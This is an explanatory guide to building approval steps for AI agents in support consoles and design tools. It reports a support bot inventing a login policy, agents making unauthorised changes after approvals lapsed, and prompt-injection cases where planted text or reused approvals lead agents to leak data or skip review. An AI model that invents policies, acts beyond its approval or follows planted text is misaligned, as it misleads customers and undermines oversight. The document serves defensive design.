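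Moffatt booked a flight to Toronto the same day for 794.98 Canadian dollars and a return flight five days later for $845.38, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. By then Moffatt had taken both flights, so an update could help later customers but came too late for Moffatt to decide differently.

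Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. To establish negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved each element and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, with the rest covering interest and fees.

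The decision is narrower than people sometimes suggest. The tribunal ordered compensation for a loss that resulted from careless information, and didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract on the airline's behalf. Air Canada relied on its terms and conditions but didn't submit the relevant part, so the tribunal didn't decide whether clear terms would have protected it. Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case doesn't show whether a language model invented the rule or someone typed it in.

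The most useful detail for a console's maker may be that the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy. The tribunal still saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, so adding "see our refund policy" to a draft doesn't replace checking what the draft promises.

An approval step might not have prevented the error. Moffatt also phoned an Air Canada representative on 11 November to ask about the size of the discount, and there was no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule about applying afterwards. A reviewer who didn't know the rule, or didn't think of it, could have approved the chatbot's answer. If that answer was stored text sent to many customers, one careful check by someone who knew the fare rules would have been more useful than a quick approval of every chat.

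In the second case, the software did invent the rule. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that those who asked for help received an email from "Sam", an AI system, saying the logouts were expected under a new login policy. Sam wrote that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a security feature, according to eWeek, but Anysphere had no such policy.

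Customers posted the answer on Reddit and Hacker News, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* describes the cancellations as reported, and nobody seems to have published a count. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, wrote on Reddit that the policy didn't exist and that an AI support bot had given the wrong answer. He apologised and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. But the story had already spread, and customers who had left would see the correction only if they were still following the discussion.

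The false policy also hid a real fault, because customers who believed the logouts were deliberate had no reason to report them as a bug. A representative at Anysphere would have had a fair chance of noticing that the policy was unfamiliar, and could have asked an engineer. Recognizing an unfamiliar policy is a different skill from spotting a badly written sentence, and a new employee might not have it.

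Neither company could have undone the harm by deleting the message. In the imagined console, if the agent wrongly tells the customer that the second charge will disappear on its own, she may miss her bank's deadline for disputing it. The $60 used earlier as the cost of a wrong reply is an average for routine cases, and a wrong reply about money or someone's rights can cost far more.

### Where products put the approval

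Zendesk's rule is close to the usual default. Replies and actions that a representative approves go out under that person's name. The console labels pre-approved actions, which Zendesk introduced on 24 February 2026, as automatic and doesn't attribute them to the representative. This is sensible because the log should name a representative only if they had a chance to refuse the action.

Zendesk recommends pre-approval for actions that only read data and for those that representatives have a record of accepting. It advises, but doesn't require, companies to keep approval for actions that write data, such as refunds.

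The company also describes two risks that matter more for writes than for reads. Auto assist may run a pre-approved action earlier or later than the procedure specifies, and it may run one whose conditions haven't been met. Suppose a procedure says to check that the second lamp is still in the warehouse, then cancel the order. If the customer opens with "Please cancel it", auto assist might cancel before checking. A business can prevent this by putting the warehouse check inside the cancellation action, rather than in an earlier step of the procedure, so that the action fails if the lamp has left.

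Some decisions are above a representative's authority. According to Zendesk, its early-access feature for these decisions lets an action flow create an approval request, wait for the outcome, and then continue or stop. In the example console, the representative could approve the $60 refund, while a larger one would go to a manager.

NiCE, which makes contact-centre software, lets administrators set approval rules by role and channel. Its *Manage Approval Workflows in Agent Workspace (Agent)* gives the example of a company that requires experienced staff to approve trainees' comments on its public Facebook page. The same company could let trainees answer private messages there without approval. The reviewer can approve, reject or edit each message.

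These rules cover messages that human representatives write, but a maker could give an AI agent the same permissions as a trainee, who can submit messages but not send them. Distinguishing between channels is also useful, because a wrong answer on a public page reaches everyone who reads it. NiCE's approval doesn't cover the first email in a new conversation, because the system creates the record of that conversation only when the representative sends the email. An agent with trainee permissions would need a separate safeguard before it could start conversations by email.

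Payment systems can enforce approval too. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains how an account administrator can require a designated reviewer to approve refunds before they take effect. The rule can also cover credit notes and changes to a customer's balance, which matters because an agent that can't issue a refund might try to get the same result with a credit note. A second check inside the payment system also helps if the console's own check has a bug.

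### When the customer confirms

Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building agents, has a setting called `require_user_confirmation` for each action. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, it determines whether the customer must confirm before the agent runs the action. Someone assessing a product might mistake this for an approval step, but no employee has to see the request.

Who confirms an action depends on the kind of agent. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* separates customer service agents from employee-facing ones, which staff use after logging in to the company's system. With an employee-facing agent, the person who clicks to confirm is presumably an employee. An assessor has to check who confirms before counting the setting as a safeguard for the company.

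Customers and employees know different things, as the disputed charge shows.

| Action | What the customer can confirm | What the company has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the second order | That she ordered it by mistake | Whether the lamp has left the warehouse |
| Refund $60 | That she wants the money back on the same card | Whether the company owes it |
| Change the delivery address | That the address is right | Whether she is the account holder |
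| Give a $20 credit for the trouble | Nothing useful | Whether the case deserves it |
| Close her account | That she wants this and knows what she will lose | Whether any payment or legal duty stands in the way |

Almost any customer will say yes if the agent asks, "Shall I refund you $60?" Her answer shows that the agent understood her request, but not that the company owes her the money. For a change of address, though, her confirmation is better evidence than a representative's approval, because the representative doesn't know where she lives.

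Customer confirmation also protects against some attacks. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends it as a defence against prompt injection. If planted text tells the agent to send the lamp to another address, the real customer can refuse. The defence fails when the attacker is the person in the chat, which is a reason to verify identity first. One of Salesforce's examples does this by emailing the customer a code.

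An agent can also do more than a person confirmed. Salesforce lets developers chain actions so that one runs immediately after another. In its example, the agent looks up an order and the software then schedules it automatically. A maker who lets the lookup run without confirmation because it only reads data could also be letting the scheduling run without confirmation, so the maker should test whether the second action requires its own.

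The example console should ask the customer to confirm that she wants only one lamp, and ask the representative to approve the second lamp's cancellation and refund together. The console's code can check the warehouse.

### Agents that reply without approval

Many companies reject the usual default and let an agent answer customers by itself. A prominent example is Fin, made by Intercom, which renamed itself Fin in 2026 and kept the old name for its help-desk software. Salesforce then agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion.

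When the agent can reply without approval, a customer who writes at two in the morning gets an answer right away, and representatives spend their time on the cases that need them. If every message needed approval, a simple chat about a delivery date could take hours.

Most of Fin's limits apply before and around the reply. A company writes procedures with the steps for each type of request, and sets permissions for the data the agent can reach. It can then test a procedure with an AI system that plays the customer, and rerun the tests after each change. According to Fin, if a message fails its safety checks, the agent passes the conversation to a person instead of answering.

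These limits can still leave the agent with a lot of power. Fin describes a refund in which the agent, without an employee, checks the order history and return period, calculates a partial credit and pays it. A company that wants human approval has to add it. Perrott's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* describes a step that pauses the procedure until an employee reviews the case and enters a decision. The agent then continues the conversation. Fin recommends this step for cases including refunds, exceptions and goodwill payments. Its reports cover these pauses in emails but not in chats, so a company has to count the chat pauses itself.

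Disputed charges often get human attention even here. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) lists transaction disputes and billing problems among the cases that can require the agent to work with an employee. In the arrangement it describes, however, the agent may read and write to outside systems and carry out actions before handing over "for confirmation", so the employee may see the case only after the money has moved. That may be fine for a change that staff can reverse, but a company that wants to prevent wrong refunds needs the agent to pause for approval before issuing one.

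Intercom also changed its pricing in the same announcement. It used to charge only when the agent resolved a conversation with no human involved, so it earned nothing from a planned handover. It now also charges when the agent completes the work a company configured it to do and then hands the conversation to a person. Intercom therefore loses less when a customer company asks for more human review.

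Fin's published resolution rates have risen quickly. Intercom's *Meet Fin 2* reported an average of 51% for an earlier version. The rate was 67% in March 2026 and is now 76%. These figures show how much work the agent saves people, but they are a poor guide to whether its answers are true. The original measure was whether the agent resolved a conversation without a human, so a customer who believes a false answer and stops writing can look much like one who got the right answer. Moffatt booked a flight after reading the chatbot's reply, and that conversation might have counted as a success at first.

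The accuracy figures are harder to use. Intercom advertised 99.9% accuracy for Fin 2. If that means one wrong reply in a thousand, it is far below the 1.25% error rate at which approving replies stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example, and would be a strong case for sending ordinary replies without approval. But the benefit of approval depends on which replies are wrong, and the 99.9% figure averages password questions with billing disputes. Fin also states that its own model, Apex 1.0, produces 65% fewer hallucinations, or invented statements, than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. That would mean hallucinations in 0.7% of replies if Sonnet 4.6's rate is 2%, or 0.07% if it is 0.2%, so a company deciding whether to drop approval needs the actual rate on its own tickets.

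Letting an agent reply without approval is easiest to defend when it repeats an answer that staff have already checked and the customer can't lose much by acting on it. Instructions for finding an invoice meet both conditions. The Cursor email failed the first condition because no policy supported it. An agent that can't find a source for an answer should pass the question to a person. Air Canada's reply failed the second condition because a grieving customer was about to spend hundreds of dollars on flights. The company should also tell customers that they are talking to software, give them an easy way to reach a person, and be willing to honour a reasonable reading of what the agent tells them. If it isn't willing to honour the agent's promises, it has good reason to review them before they are sent.

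A console can apply different rules to different actions within one ticket. When the complaint about the lamp arrives overnight, the agent can immediately send a fixed message saying that the company has received it and that a representative will check the two payments in the morning. It can then gather the orders and prepare the refund and the reply. In the morning, the representative has a case ready to review, and the customer already knows that the company received her message.

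## The design tool, action by action

The company that sells the lamp is also redesigning its online shop. A designer selects the lamp's product card and asks the agent to shorten the description and move the picture to the left. The card has a picture, a sixty-word description, a price and an "Add to basket" button. A copywriter and a developer have the same file open. This morning the copywriter added "Bulb not included" to the description, because customers kept returning lamps that they thought were faulty. The legal team has left a comment on the price. The button is a linked copy of a shared component, so it changes whenever the design team changes that component.

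The agent reads the card, checks its fonts and colours, and prepares a version with 22 words of text. The new card looks better, but the line about the bulb has gone.

This agent has the six tools described earlier and can also inspect styles, delete pages and export files. The verdicts below come from applying the six questions to a file that several people share.

| Action | Verdict | Reason | When the verdict changes |
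|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the selection | Free | Only the designer reads it | Another company's model writes the summary (approval, or a setting agreed in advance) |
| Inspect styles | Free | Reads fonts, colours and component links | The same tool can also edit (check each call) |
| Add a comment | Free, with a mark showing that the agent wrote it | Teammates can answer or delete it | Clients can see it (approval) |
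| Create a variant beside the original | Free | The original stays where it was | The agent makes so many copies that colleagues lose track of the page (set a limit) |
| Replace the selection | Approval | It can remove things that nobody misses until later | The file is a private draft and one undo reverses the whole edit (free) |
| Edit a shared component | Approval by the component's owner | Every screen that uses it changes | The agent works on a branch (free until somebody merges it) |
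| Delete a page | Approval | Nobody may be looking at the page when it goes | The agent made the page during this task and nobody else has edited it (free) |
| Export | Free to the designer's own computer | It copies the design without changing it | The file goes somewhere that other people can open (approval) |
| Publish | Approval | Outsiders see the result and may save it | None in ordinary design work |

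Deleting a page calls for less strict control than deleting a ticket, because design tools usually keep old versions of a file and designers sometimes delete pages to tidy up. But an agent that is only shortening a card has no reason to delete a page, so the maker can leave the page-deletion tool off the list for such tasks.

An agent can export a private file to the public web while trying to import it into a design program. Composio's *How to connect Canva MCP with ChatGPT Work* reproduces the tool descriptions that Canva, a popular design program, gives to agents. One tool imports files only from public web addresses, so an agent with a private file could first upload it to a public hosting site. Canva forbids this unless the user insists after a full warning, because it "irreversibly publishes the user's content to the open internet". The ban is only an instruction to the model, so a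 cautious maker would also limit where the agent can upload files.

### What a replacement can destroy

If the copywriter typed "Bulb not included" straight into the card, that text may exist nowhere else. Spacing that somebody spent an hour adjusting by eye may not be saved anywhere else either.

A lost component link is harder to see. If the agent replaces a linked button with a newly drawn one, the two look identical. But when the design team later changes the master component from blue to green, the lamp's button stays blue. In *Branching In Figma*, Phoenix Group instructs its designers to update existing components instead of deleting and recreating them.

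Replacing a card can also lose people's comments and edits. If the design tool attaches comments to objects, deleting the old card may delete the legal team's question about the price or leave it on an empty part of the canvas. If the copywriter fixes a typo in the old card while the agent is preparing the new one, the replacement brings the typo back.

A maker can avoid some of this damage by having the agent change existing objects instead of replacing them. Canva's editing tool does this for many changes, such as replacing a few words or moving and resizing an element. In the imagined tool, these edits would keep the button's link and leave the comment attached. The line about the bulb would still be lost, because the software can't distinguish a sentence the designer wanted to cut from one the shop needs.

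### Undo, version history and branches

Undo is the quickest remedy, but an agent complicates it. One request may produce thirty small edits, so a designer who presses undo ten times is left with a card that is partly old and partly new. For *ECHO*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who often make slides with AI tools. Four feared irreversible damage to finished work. Three described having to rebuild a diagram, an animation or a linked chart that an AI edit had corrupted. The interviewees wanted an undo that reverses a whole AI edit at once. The researchers built one that saves the file before every change, and in a test on 11 real presentations it restored each file exactly.

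Even a good undo has limits. In many programs the undo history ends when the user closes the file. If the designer notices the missing line after twenty further edits, they have to undo those twenty to reach the agent's change. In *My experience with Figma Agent*, Prykhodko (2026) praised the trial version for rarely breaking an existing design, but wanted a simpler way than Figma's version history to step back through the agent's changes while working.

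Version history keeps older states of the whole file after the session ends, but it may not contain the line about the bulb. According to DesignCode, a site with design tutorials, Figma saves a version when nobody has edited the file for 30 minutes. If three people work without a break from nine until noon, Figma might therefore save no automatic version in that time. If the copywriter adds the line at ten and the agent removes it at eleven, no saved version would contain it. DesignCode also reports that the history goes back 30 days on the free plan and is unlimited on paid plans. A small shop on the free plan that notices a rise in returned lamps after two months would be too late to recover the line from the history.

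Saving a version before each agent request closes the first gap. Once the user enables checkpoints, the AI assistant in Unity's game-building software saves the project's state at every prompt before it changes anything, according to Unity's *Checkpoints in Assistant*.

Restoring an old version, like undoing a whole page, can erase colleagues' later work. In Figma, it replaces the current state of the file, according to Trupeer's *How to see version history in Figma*, so it is safer to copy the old version and take the missing sentence from the copy. Adobe's simpler design program, Express, has a button in its version history that creates such a copy. In a *Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool AntiGravity describes a restore button that offered to delete files the agent had created or changed after the chosen point, instead of returning them to their earlier content. One report doesn't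 show how common the fault is, but it is a good reason to list what a restore will remove before the user confirms it.

A branch is a separate copy of a file that a team can change and later merge into the original. The agent's mistakes stay on the branch until somebody merges them, and Phoenix Group asks for reviews from at least two colleagues before that happens. Two reviewers make sense for a component that many screens share, but few teams would accept that requirement for a shorter product description. If the original changes while the branch is open, the two versions can conflict. LogRocket explains that teams resolve conflicts in Figma's review stage before merging, but somebody still has to decide whether to keep the copywriter's sentence or the agent's.

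None of these methods changes a copy that has already been exported. If the designer exports the card for a client on Tuesday and restores the missing line on Wednesday, the client still has Tuesday's version. Canva's *Design edit handoff* advises developers to give users a link to the editable design alongside any export, since the exported file is static.

### What Figma, Adobe and Canva do

Figma's agent edits the designer's working file directly, according to Muzli's *Figma Just Put an Agent Inside Your File* (2026). It was generally available by mid-October 2026, according to the company's announcements in Releasebot's *Figma Release Notes*. Prykhodko found that for major changes the agent often built a new version in a separate frame and kept the previous one. This is good practice, but it is left to the model, so a maker who wants the original kept every time has to enforce that in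 code.

*AI agent working directly on Figma Canvas* (Design Compass, 2026) reports that since March 2026 other companies' agents have also been able to edit Figma files, through a tool called `use_figma`. According to Figma's instructions for agents, the tool runs JavaScript inside the file that can inspect, create, edit or delete objects. The host application therefore faces the same problem as with `reply_to_customer`. If it asks for approval of every call, it interrupts the designer even when the agent is only checking a font, but if it always allows the tool, the agent can delete a page without asking.

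Two of Figma's other rules help somewhat. A script that hits an error changes nothing, so it can't leave a card half rebuilt, though a script can still run without an error and make the wrong change. The agent also has to return the identifier of every object it created or changed, so that later calls can find and check them. A host could use the same list to highlight the agent's work for the designer. The rule doesn't mention deleted objects, so the host would need to compare the page before and after to find a missing line.

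Users of Photoshop's AI Assistant, which entered public beta on web and mobile in March 2026, can have edits applied automatically or get step-by-step guidance, according to Adobe's *Image editing just got smarter with AI in Photoshop and Firefly* (2026). Adobe presents the guidance as a way to learn, so an assessor shouldn't count it as an approval step without testing it. Firefly AI Assistant, which Adobe announced a month later in *Introducing Firefly AI Assistant* (2026), carries out multi-step tasks across Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and other programs. If a task goes wrong in the second program, undoing the last step in the fifth won't help much, so a maker of a similar assistant would need one record of changes that covers all the programs.

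Canva separates editing from saving. The agent opens an "editing transaction", makes changes in a draft, and then either commits them to the design or cancels. Canva discards the edits if the agent never commits them, according to *commit-editing-transaction*. Under the tool descriptions that Composio reproduces, the agent should make draft edits without pausing for confirmation, but show the user the changes and get explicit approval before committing them, which matches the usual default.

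However, another passage in the same descriptions instructs the agent to show a preview and then commit "unless the user explicitly asks to cancel". Only this second instruction treats a designer's silence as approval. A model could follow either one, so a host that requires approval should hold the commit call in its own code until the designer approves.

Canva also protects edits that a colleague makes during the agent's transaction. If the copywriter changes the design in a browser during that time, the agent's commit can fail. The agent then has to cancel, start again from the current design and repeat its edits. The designer should see the new result before the agent saves it, since it may differ from the one they approved.

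Canva asks for approval earlier in one common job, working through reviewers' comments on a presentation. Its instructions for an agent doing this job, reproduced in skills.sh's *canva-implement-feedback*, tell the agent to read and sort every comment, then show the user a plan. Once the user approves, the agent edits and saves without asking again, then shows a picture of the result. Anthropic's *Canva*, the page for a plugin that connects Claude to Canva and can also act on comments, says that all edits go through "a preview-and-approve flow" before they are saved. An assessor should find out whether the preview is a list of intended changes or the finished design.

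As with rewrite_selection, the designer needs a finished card to check, because a plan to "shorten the description" doesn't show that the agent will cut the line about the bulb. Asking beforehand makes more sense when the edits take a long time, because it can catch a misunderstanding before the agent does all that work. Asking once at the start can also replace a dozen separate questions about reviewers who disagree.

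### The dispute over replacing

The main argument for approving every replacement is that the designer won't notice some losses. Someone who asked for shorter text and a picture on the left will check the length and the picture. They may not look for a sentence that a colleague added this morning, and the copywriter, who would notice it was gone, may never see the change. Ownership is a second argument, since people who spend two hours tuning a chart may reasonably want to decide what happens to it, even if an undo could bring it back. Fu and colleagues' interviewees kept AI away from finished documents for this reason, although they thought it could save them the most time there. An approval step might persuade such people to use the agent more.

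Opponents of requiring approval to move a picture can point out that the designer is already looking at the card, will notice a misplaced picture within a second, and can undo the move with two keys. Design work also involves many small attempts, and asking for approval before each one would make the agent slower than dragging the picture by hand.

An experiment by Fu and colleagues gives some support for requiring approval. Fourteen people, most of them students, each made a five-slide academic presentation twice, once using PowerPoint with ChatGPT in a separate window and once using ECHO, which shows a plan for each edit and waits for the user to confirm it. With ECHO, the average time fell from 17.8 to 13.2 minutes, and participants' ratings of their workload fell from 82.6 to 65.4 out of 100. They gave an average of 11.4 instructions per task, roughly one every 70 seconds, so they must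 have seen plans very often, but their frustration ratings still fell by more than a third.

ECHO had other advantages that could explain this. Users could click on an element instead of describing it and apply one style to all the slides, while in the other condition they had to copy text between two programs. A fair test of confirmation would compare ECHO with a version that applied each edit immediately, but the researchers didn't run one.

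Participants confirmed 81.3% of the plans and refused almost one in five. Claude Code users refuse a much smaller share of single requests. Participants still had to see the layout to judge some changes, and they used undo 1.7 times per task, typically because something they had agreed to move ended up in a slightly different place than they had imagined.

Other studies suggest that people like control over individual changes, provided there are enough changes to justify it. *Semantic Commit* (2025) tested a tool for updating the written instructions that an AI system works from. Participants liked being able to accept or reject each change in place, and made an average of 5.83 edits, compared with 3.5 in the other tool tested. The extra edits show more involvement, but they don't necessarily mean the text was better. One participant called the confirmation steps "overkill" when the tool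 found only a few conflicts. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), participants wanted to compare the image before and after an AI edit. They expected some edits to fail, and asked for an easy way to inspect, reverse and refine them.

Both sides are right, but about different mistakes. By the earlier calculation, approving a replacement is worthwhile unless designers undo at least about 98% of the bad ones in time. They may well manage that for a misplaced picture, but probably not for a missing sentence. Approval won't catch an unlinked button, because it looks the same in both versions. The remedy is to edit the existing button rather than replace it. In a shared file, the best default is to ask for approval once per task, when the designer has finished experimenting and is about to replace the original. Until then,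 the agent can make as many attempts as the designer likes without asking.

### Preview, copy or undo

Makers have three designs to choose from that avoid both a bare request and an unannounced change.

A preview with accept and reject buttons suits edits with several parts, such as the card's new text and new layout. The designer can accept the layout and reject the text, and the old wording appears beside the new. The preview works best when the designer is present and nobody else is changing the same object. For a single colour change, the extra click adds more work than it saves.

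Having the agent edit a copy beside the original is better when it works unattended or several people have to choose between versions. The designer can start the task before lunch, and the copywriter can compare the two cards and point out the missing line. Canva's instructions for translating a design also have the agent translate a copy and leave the original alone. But copies accumulate, so after a week the file may hold six lamp cards, and the developer may build the wrong one. A copy at the edge of the page also doesn't show how the card fits between its neighbours, so a longer card that would push the next row down can look fine by itself.

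When the designer is watching, the agent can immediately make small, visible changes, such as moving a picture or brightening a photo, without discussing them first, as long as there is a prominent undo. The undo should reverse the whole request in one step, stay available after the designer clicks elsewhere, and leave colleagues' later edits alone. If the software maker can't provide this kind of undo, the agent should show a preview or work on a copy instead.

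For the lamp, the agent can combine immediate edits with a final review. It makes a copy where the designer can try out layouts, and applies each edit immediately. When the designer chooses the final version, the tool shows it beside the original with the deleted words marked. The designer sees "Bulb not included" crossed out and restores it.

### One edit at four scopes

The same edit, removing the line about the bulb, needs different treatment in different places.

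| Where the edit happens | Who may be affected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's private draft | The designer | Free, with an undo for the whole request |
| A file the team shares | The copywriter and the developer | Approval by the designer, who compares both versions |
| A card component that 200 screens use | Every team with one of those screens | Approval by the component's owner, after a check of all 200 |
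| A published page | Customers | Approval by the person responsible for the page |

A private draft is harmless only while it stays private. When the designer pastes the card into the shared file, the agent's earlier edits, which needed no approval, go with it. The tool should therefore compare the card's text with the original at that point, even if the agent has made no new change.

A reviewer can't judge the component change from a few examples. Suppose the new layout breaks on four of the 200 screens because their product names are too long. A reviewer who opens ten screens at random has only about a 19% chance of seeing one that broke. The software should check every screen for text that no longer fits and show the owner the ones with problems. In October 2026 Figma previewed a "system map" for tracking changes and dependencies in a company's shared designs, which could help a reviewer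 find the affected screens.

The agent may not know which of these edits it is making. If the selected card is the master component, an ordinary replace_selection call changes all 200 screens. The tool's code has to check what the designer selected and apply the stricter rule if it is the master component, rather than choosing the rule by the tool's name.

The maker first has to find out whether editing the design changes what visitors see on a published page. In many teams a developer builds the page separately, so another person can catch a mistake in the design file before it reaches visitors. That separation is getting weaker. In October 2026 Figma began adding a database and a content system to Make, its tool for building apps, and it hosts them together with the designs. If a saved edit goes live immediately, saving needs the same approval as publishing. Restoring the line about the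 bulb an hour later corrects the page for the next visitor, but anyone who ordered in the meantime will still receive a lamp that doesn't light.

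## Building the approval step

Both example products now require approval before sending a reply or replacing a selection. Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, points out that popular toolkits let developers add a pause for approval with one line of code. It is harder to make sure that the software runs exactly what the reviewer saw, and that the reviewer saw enough to know whether to refuse.

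### From proposal to result

On the ticket about the cracked lamp, an approval step works like this.

1. The agent proposes a send_reply call with a ticket number, an address and a text.
2. Before running anything, the console's code checks the rule for that tool.
3. Replies need approval and nobody has decided on this one, so the code records a request, pauses the run and saves its state. The state includes the pending call and any decisions people have already made.
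4. The representative approves, edits or rejects the reply.
5. The console loads the saved state and continues the same run. It sends an approved reply. After a rejection, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call, and can write a new draft or stop.

With OpenAI's toolkit, the central part of the code is short.

```typescript
const sendReply = tool({
  name: "send_reply",
  description: "Send a reply to the customer on a ticket.",
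  parameters: z.object({
    ticketId: z.number(),
    to: z.string(),
    text: z.string(),
  }),
  needsApproval: true,
  execute: async (reply) => deliverApproved(reply),
});

let result = await run(agent, "Answer ticket 4182.");

while (result.interruptions?.length) {
  for (const call of result.interruptions) {
    const decision = await askReviewer(call);
    if (decision.approved) result.state.approve(call);
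    else result.state.reject(call, { message: decision.reason });
  }
  result = await run(agent, result.state);
}
```

The developer has to write `askReviewer`, which shows the review screen, and `deliverApproved`, which sends the message. OpenAI publishes a shorter sample whose loop approves every pending call automatically. A developer who pastes it in unchanged will have an approval step with no human reviewer.

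If the representative is at lunch, the console can store the state in a database and resume later. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* warns that this state includes the application's own context, so developers should keep passwords and keys out of it. It also recommends saving a version number with the state, because the maker may have changed the agent by the time somebody answers.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a different design for requests that wait for days. The developer writes the task as a workflow, a series of steps that the hosting company stores and restarts, including a `waitForApproval()` step. In Cloudflare's example of an expense claim, this step waits up to seven days. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. This design would suit a large refund that needs a manager's approval, but it is more than a console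 needs when the representative already has the ticket open.

While it waits for approval, the agent can do other work. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system in which the agent receives a number for the pending request and may tell the user about the wait or continue with another task. In a support console, if the agent proposes a refund and a reply confirming it, the representative might reject the refund but approve the reply. The maker should link the two requests so that the reply can't go out without the refund.

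A rejection should include a short reason, such as "the order total is $60", so that the agent can correct the call instead of repeating it. In LangChain, another widely used toolkit, a reviewer can approve, edit, reject or "respond". The "respond" option is meant for tools that ask a person a question, but developers could easily misuse it for rejections. According to LangChain's *human in the loop*, the model treats such a response as a successful result. If a representative used it to reject a reply to a customer, the agent might record that the customer had received an answer.

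### Keeping the rule out of the model's hands

An instruction such as "never send without approval" works only while the model follows it, and planted text can override it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) adds that an auditor can't easily check how the model interpreted such a rule. Holloran points out that someone can persuade a model to ignore an instruction, but not to skip an `if` statement that runs after the model has made its call.

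Even without an attack, models can break a rule because they don't check whether its conditions still hold. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave agents tasks with a written rule that they could make a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, remained valid. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. When nobody told the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task with an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. Often the agents had no way to find out. But in 14 of the runs their own tools would have shown that the approval or a condition had changed, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. When a notice arrived in time, the totals fell to one and zero. These models follow the rule when told the facts, but a customer can write or a manager can withdraw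 an approval after the agent's last check.

The check therefore belongs in the code that performs the action. OpenAI gives the same advice because some agent-level checks in its toolkit run only for the first or last agent in a chain, so a handover between agents can skip them.

A pause also protects only the calls that pass through it. If the agent can run code and access the mail account's password, it can send an email without calling send_reply. The agent should therefore hold no credential that can send or overwrite. A separate service can keep the mail password and send a message only when it finds a valid approval for it. In the design tool, the agent can have permission to read the page and write to copies, while only the code that applies approved replacements can change the original. An agent that operates a browser might click "Approve" itself, so the console should accept decisions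 only from a person's own login, which the agent can't use.

Santos-Grueiro built a stricter version for products in which one service records approvals and another makes the change. The first service issues a permit for one exact change. The permit expires and works only once. The second service uses it up in the same step that makes the change. The whole process typically took about 50 milliseconds, which a representative wouldn't notice. The protection fails if any part of the product can make the change without a permit, so the product's maker has to find those routes first.

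### Tying the approval to one call

Approving the act of sending a message is different from approving a specific message to a specific person. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a case in which Alice's approval covers the next message the agent sends, whatever it contains. Planted text makes the agent send her private data first. The software allows this because her approval is still unused, then refuses the reply she meant to send because the approval has been used. If her approval covers only the exact recipient and text, the attempt to send her data fails.

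Commercial products have had this kind of flaw. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published notices of flaws, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the software ran something the approval had not covered, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. For example, Cursor showed the user a command but hid some of its inputs, and OpenClaw ran an approved command in a different folder. Thirteen of the 17 notices concern OpenClaw, so the collection is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

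The remedy is to store the complete call when the agent proposes it, show the reviewer that stored copy, and run only that copy. For example, Pan and Hou's system saves every input at the approval step and resumes from the saved copy. The record for each example tool needs three kinds of information.

| | send_reply | replace_selection |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The ticket and every recipient's actual address | The page and the identifiers of the selected objects |
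| Content | The full text and all attachments | A frozen copy of the new design |
| What the reviewer relied on | The latest message in the ticket, and the order record | The version of the original objects |

The target has to be specific because "the customer on this ticket" may mean somebody else after a colleague merges two tickets, and "the current selection" changes whenever the designer clicks on something. The new design has to be frozen because people can still edit a variant on a shared page after the designer approves it.

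Before acting, the software compares the proposed call with the record, often by using a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any character of the content changes. OpenAI's toolkit ties each decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its inputs. LangChain's default mode matches decisions to calls by their order in a list, so a review screen that sorted refunds by amount could attach a rejection to the wrong refund. For new agents, LangChain recommends a newer mode in which each decision specifies the call it applies to.

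If the recipient, text or target changes after approval, the console has to get approval again. When the representative makes the change on the review screen, clicking "Send" approves the edited version, which the console then stores and sends. OpenAI's guide describes only approving and rejecting, so a maker using that toolkit has to build the editing feature. The console should also tell the agent what the representative changed. LangChain warns that after a large edit the model may reconsider its approach and call the tool again, which in a support console could mean a second email, so the second call needs its own approval.

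### When something changes during the wait

An approval can match the call exactly and still be out of date. Suppose the agent proposes a reply at 10:02 offering the owner of the cracked lamp a $60 refund. The representative opens the request at 10:04. At 10:05 the customer writes, "Actually, could you send a new one? It's a present for Saturday." The representative approves the request at 10:06. Without a further check, the customer receives a refund instead of the replacement she asked for.

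The sending service can prevent this by comparing the latest message in the ticket with the one in the approval record. If they differ, it holds the reply and shows the representative the new message. If the customer only wrote "Thanks!", the representative can send the reply anyway, which is a new approval based on the current conversation.

Support software already does this for human representatives. Freshdesk's "Traffic cop" feature stops a reply when the sender hasn't seen the latest developments on the ticket, then displays them. According to Help Scout's *Prevent Duplicate Replies With Collision Detection*, its console pauses a reply if a colleague has added a reply or note that the sender may not have seen, then lets the sender send, edit or discard the paused reply. The conditions Help Scout lists concern colleagues, so a maker who copied them exactly would miss the message about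 Saturday.

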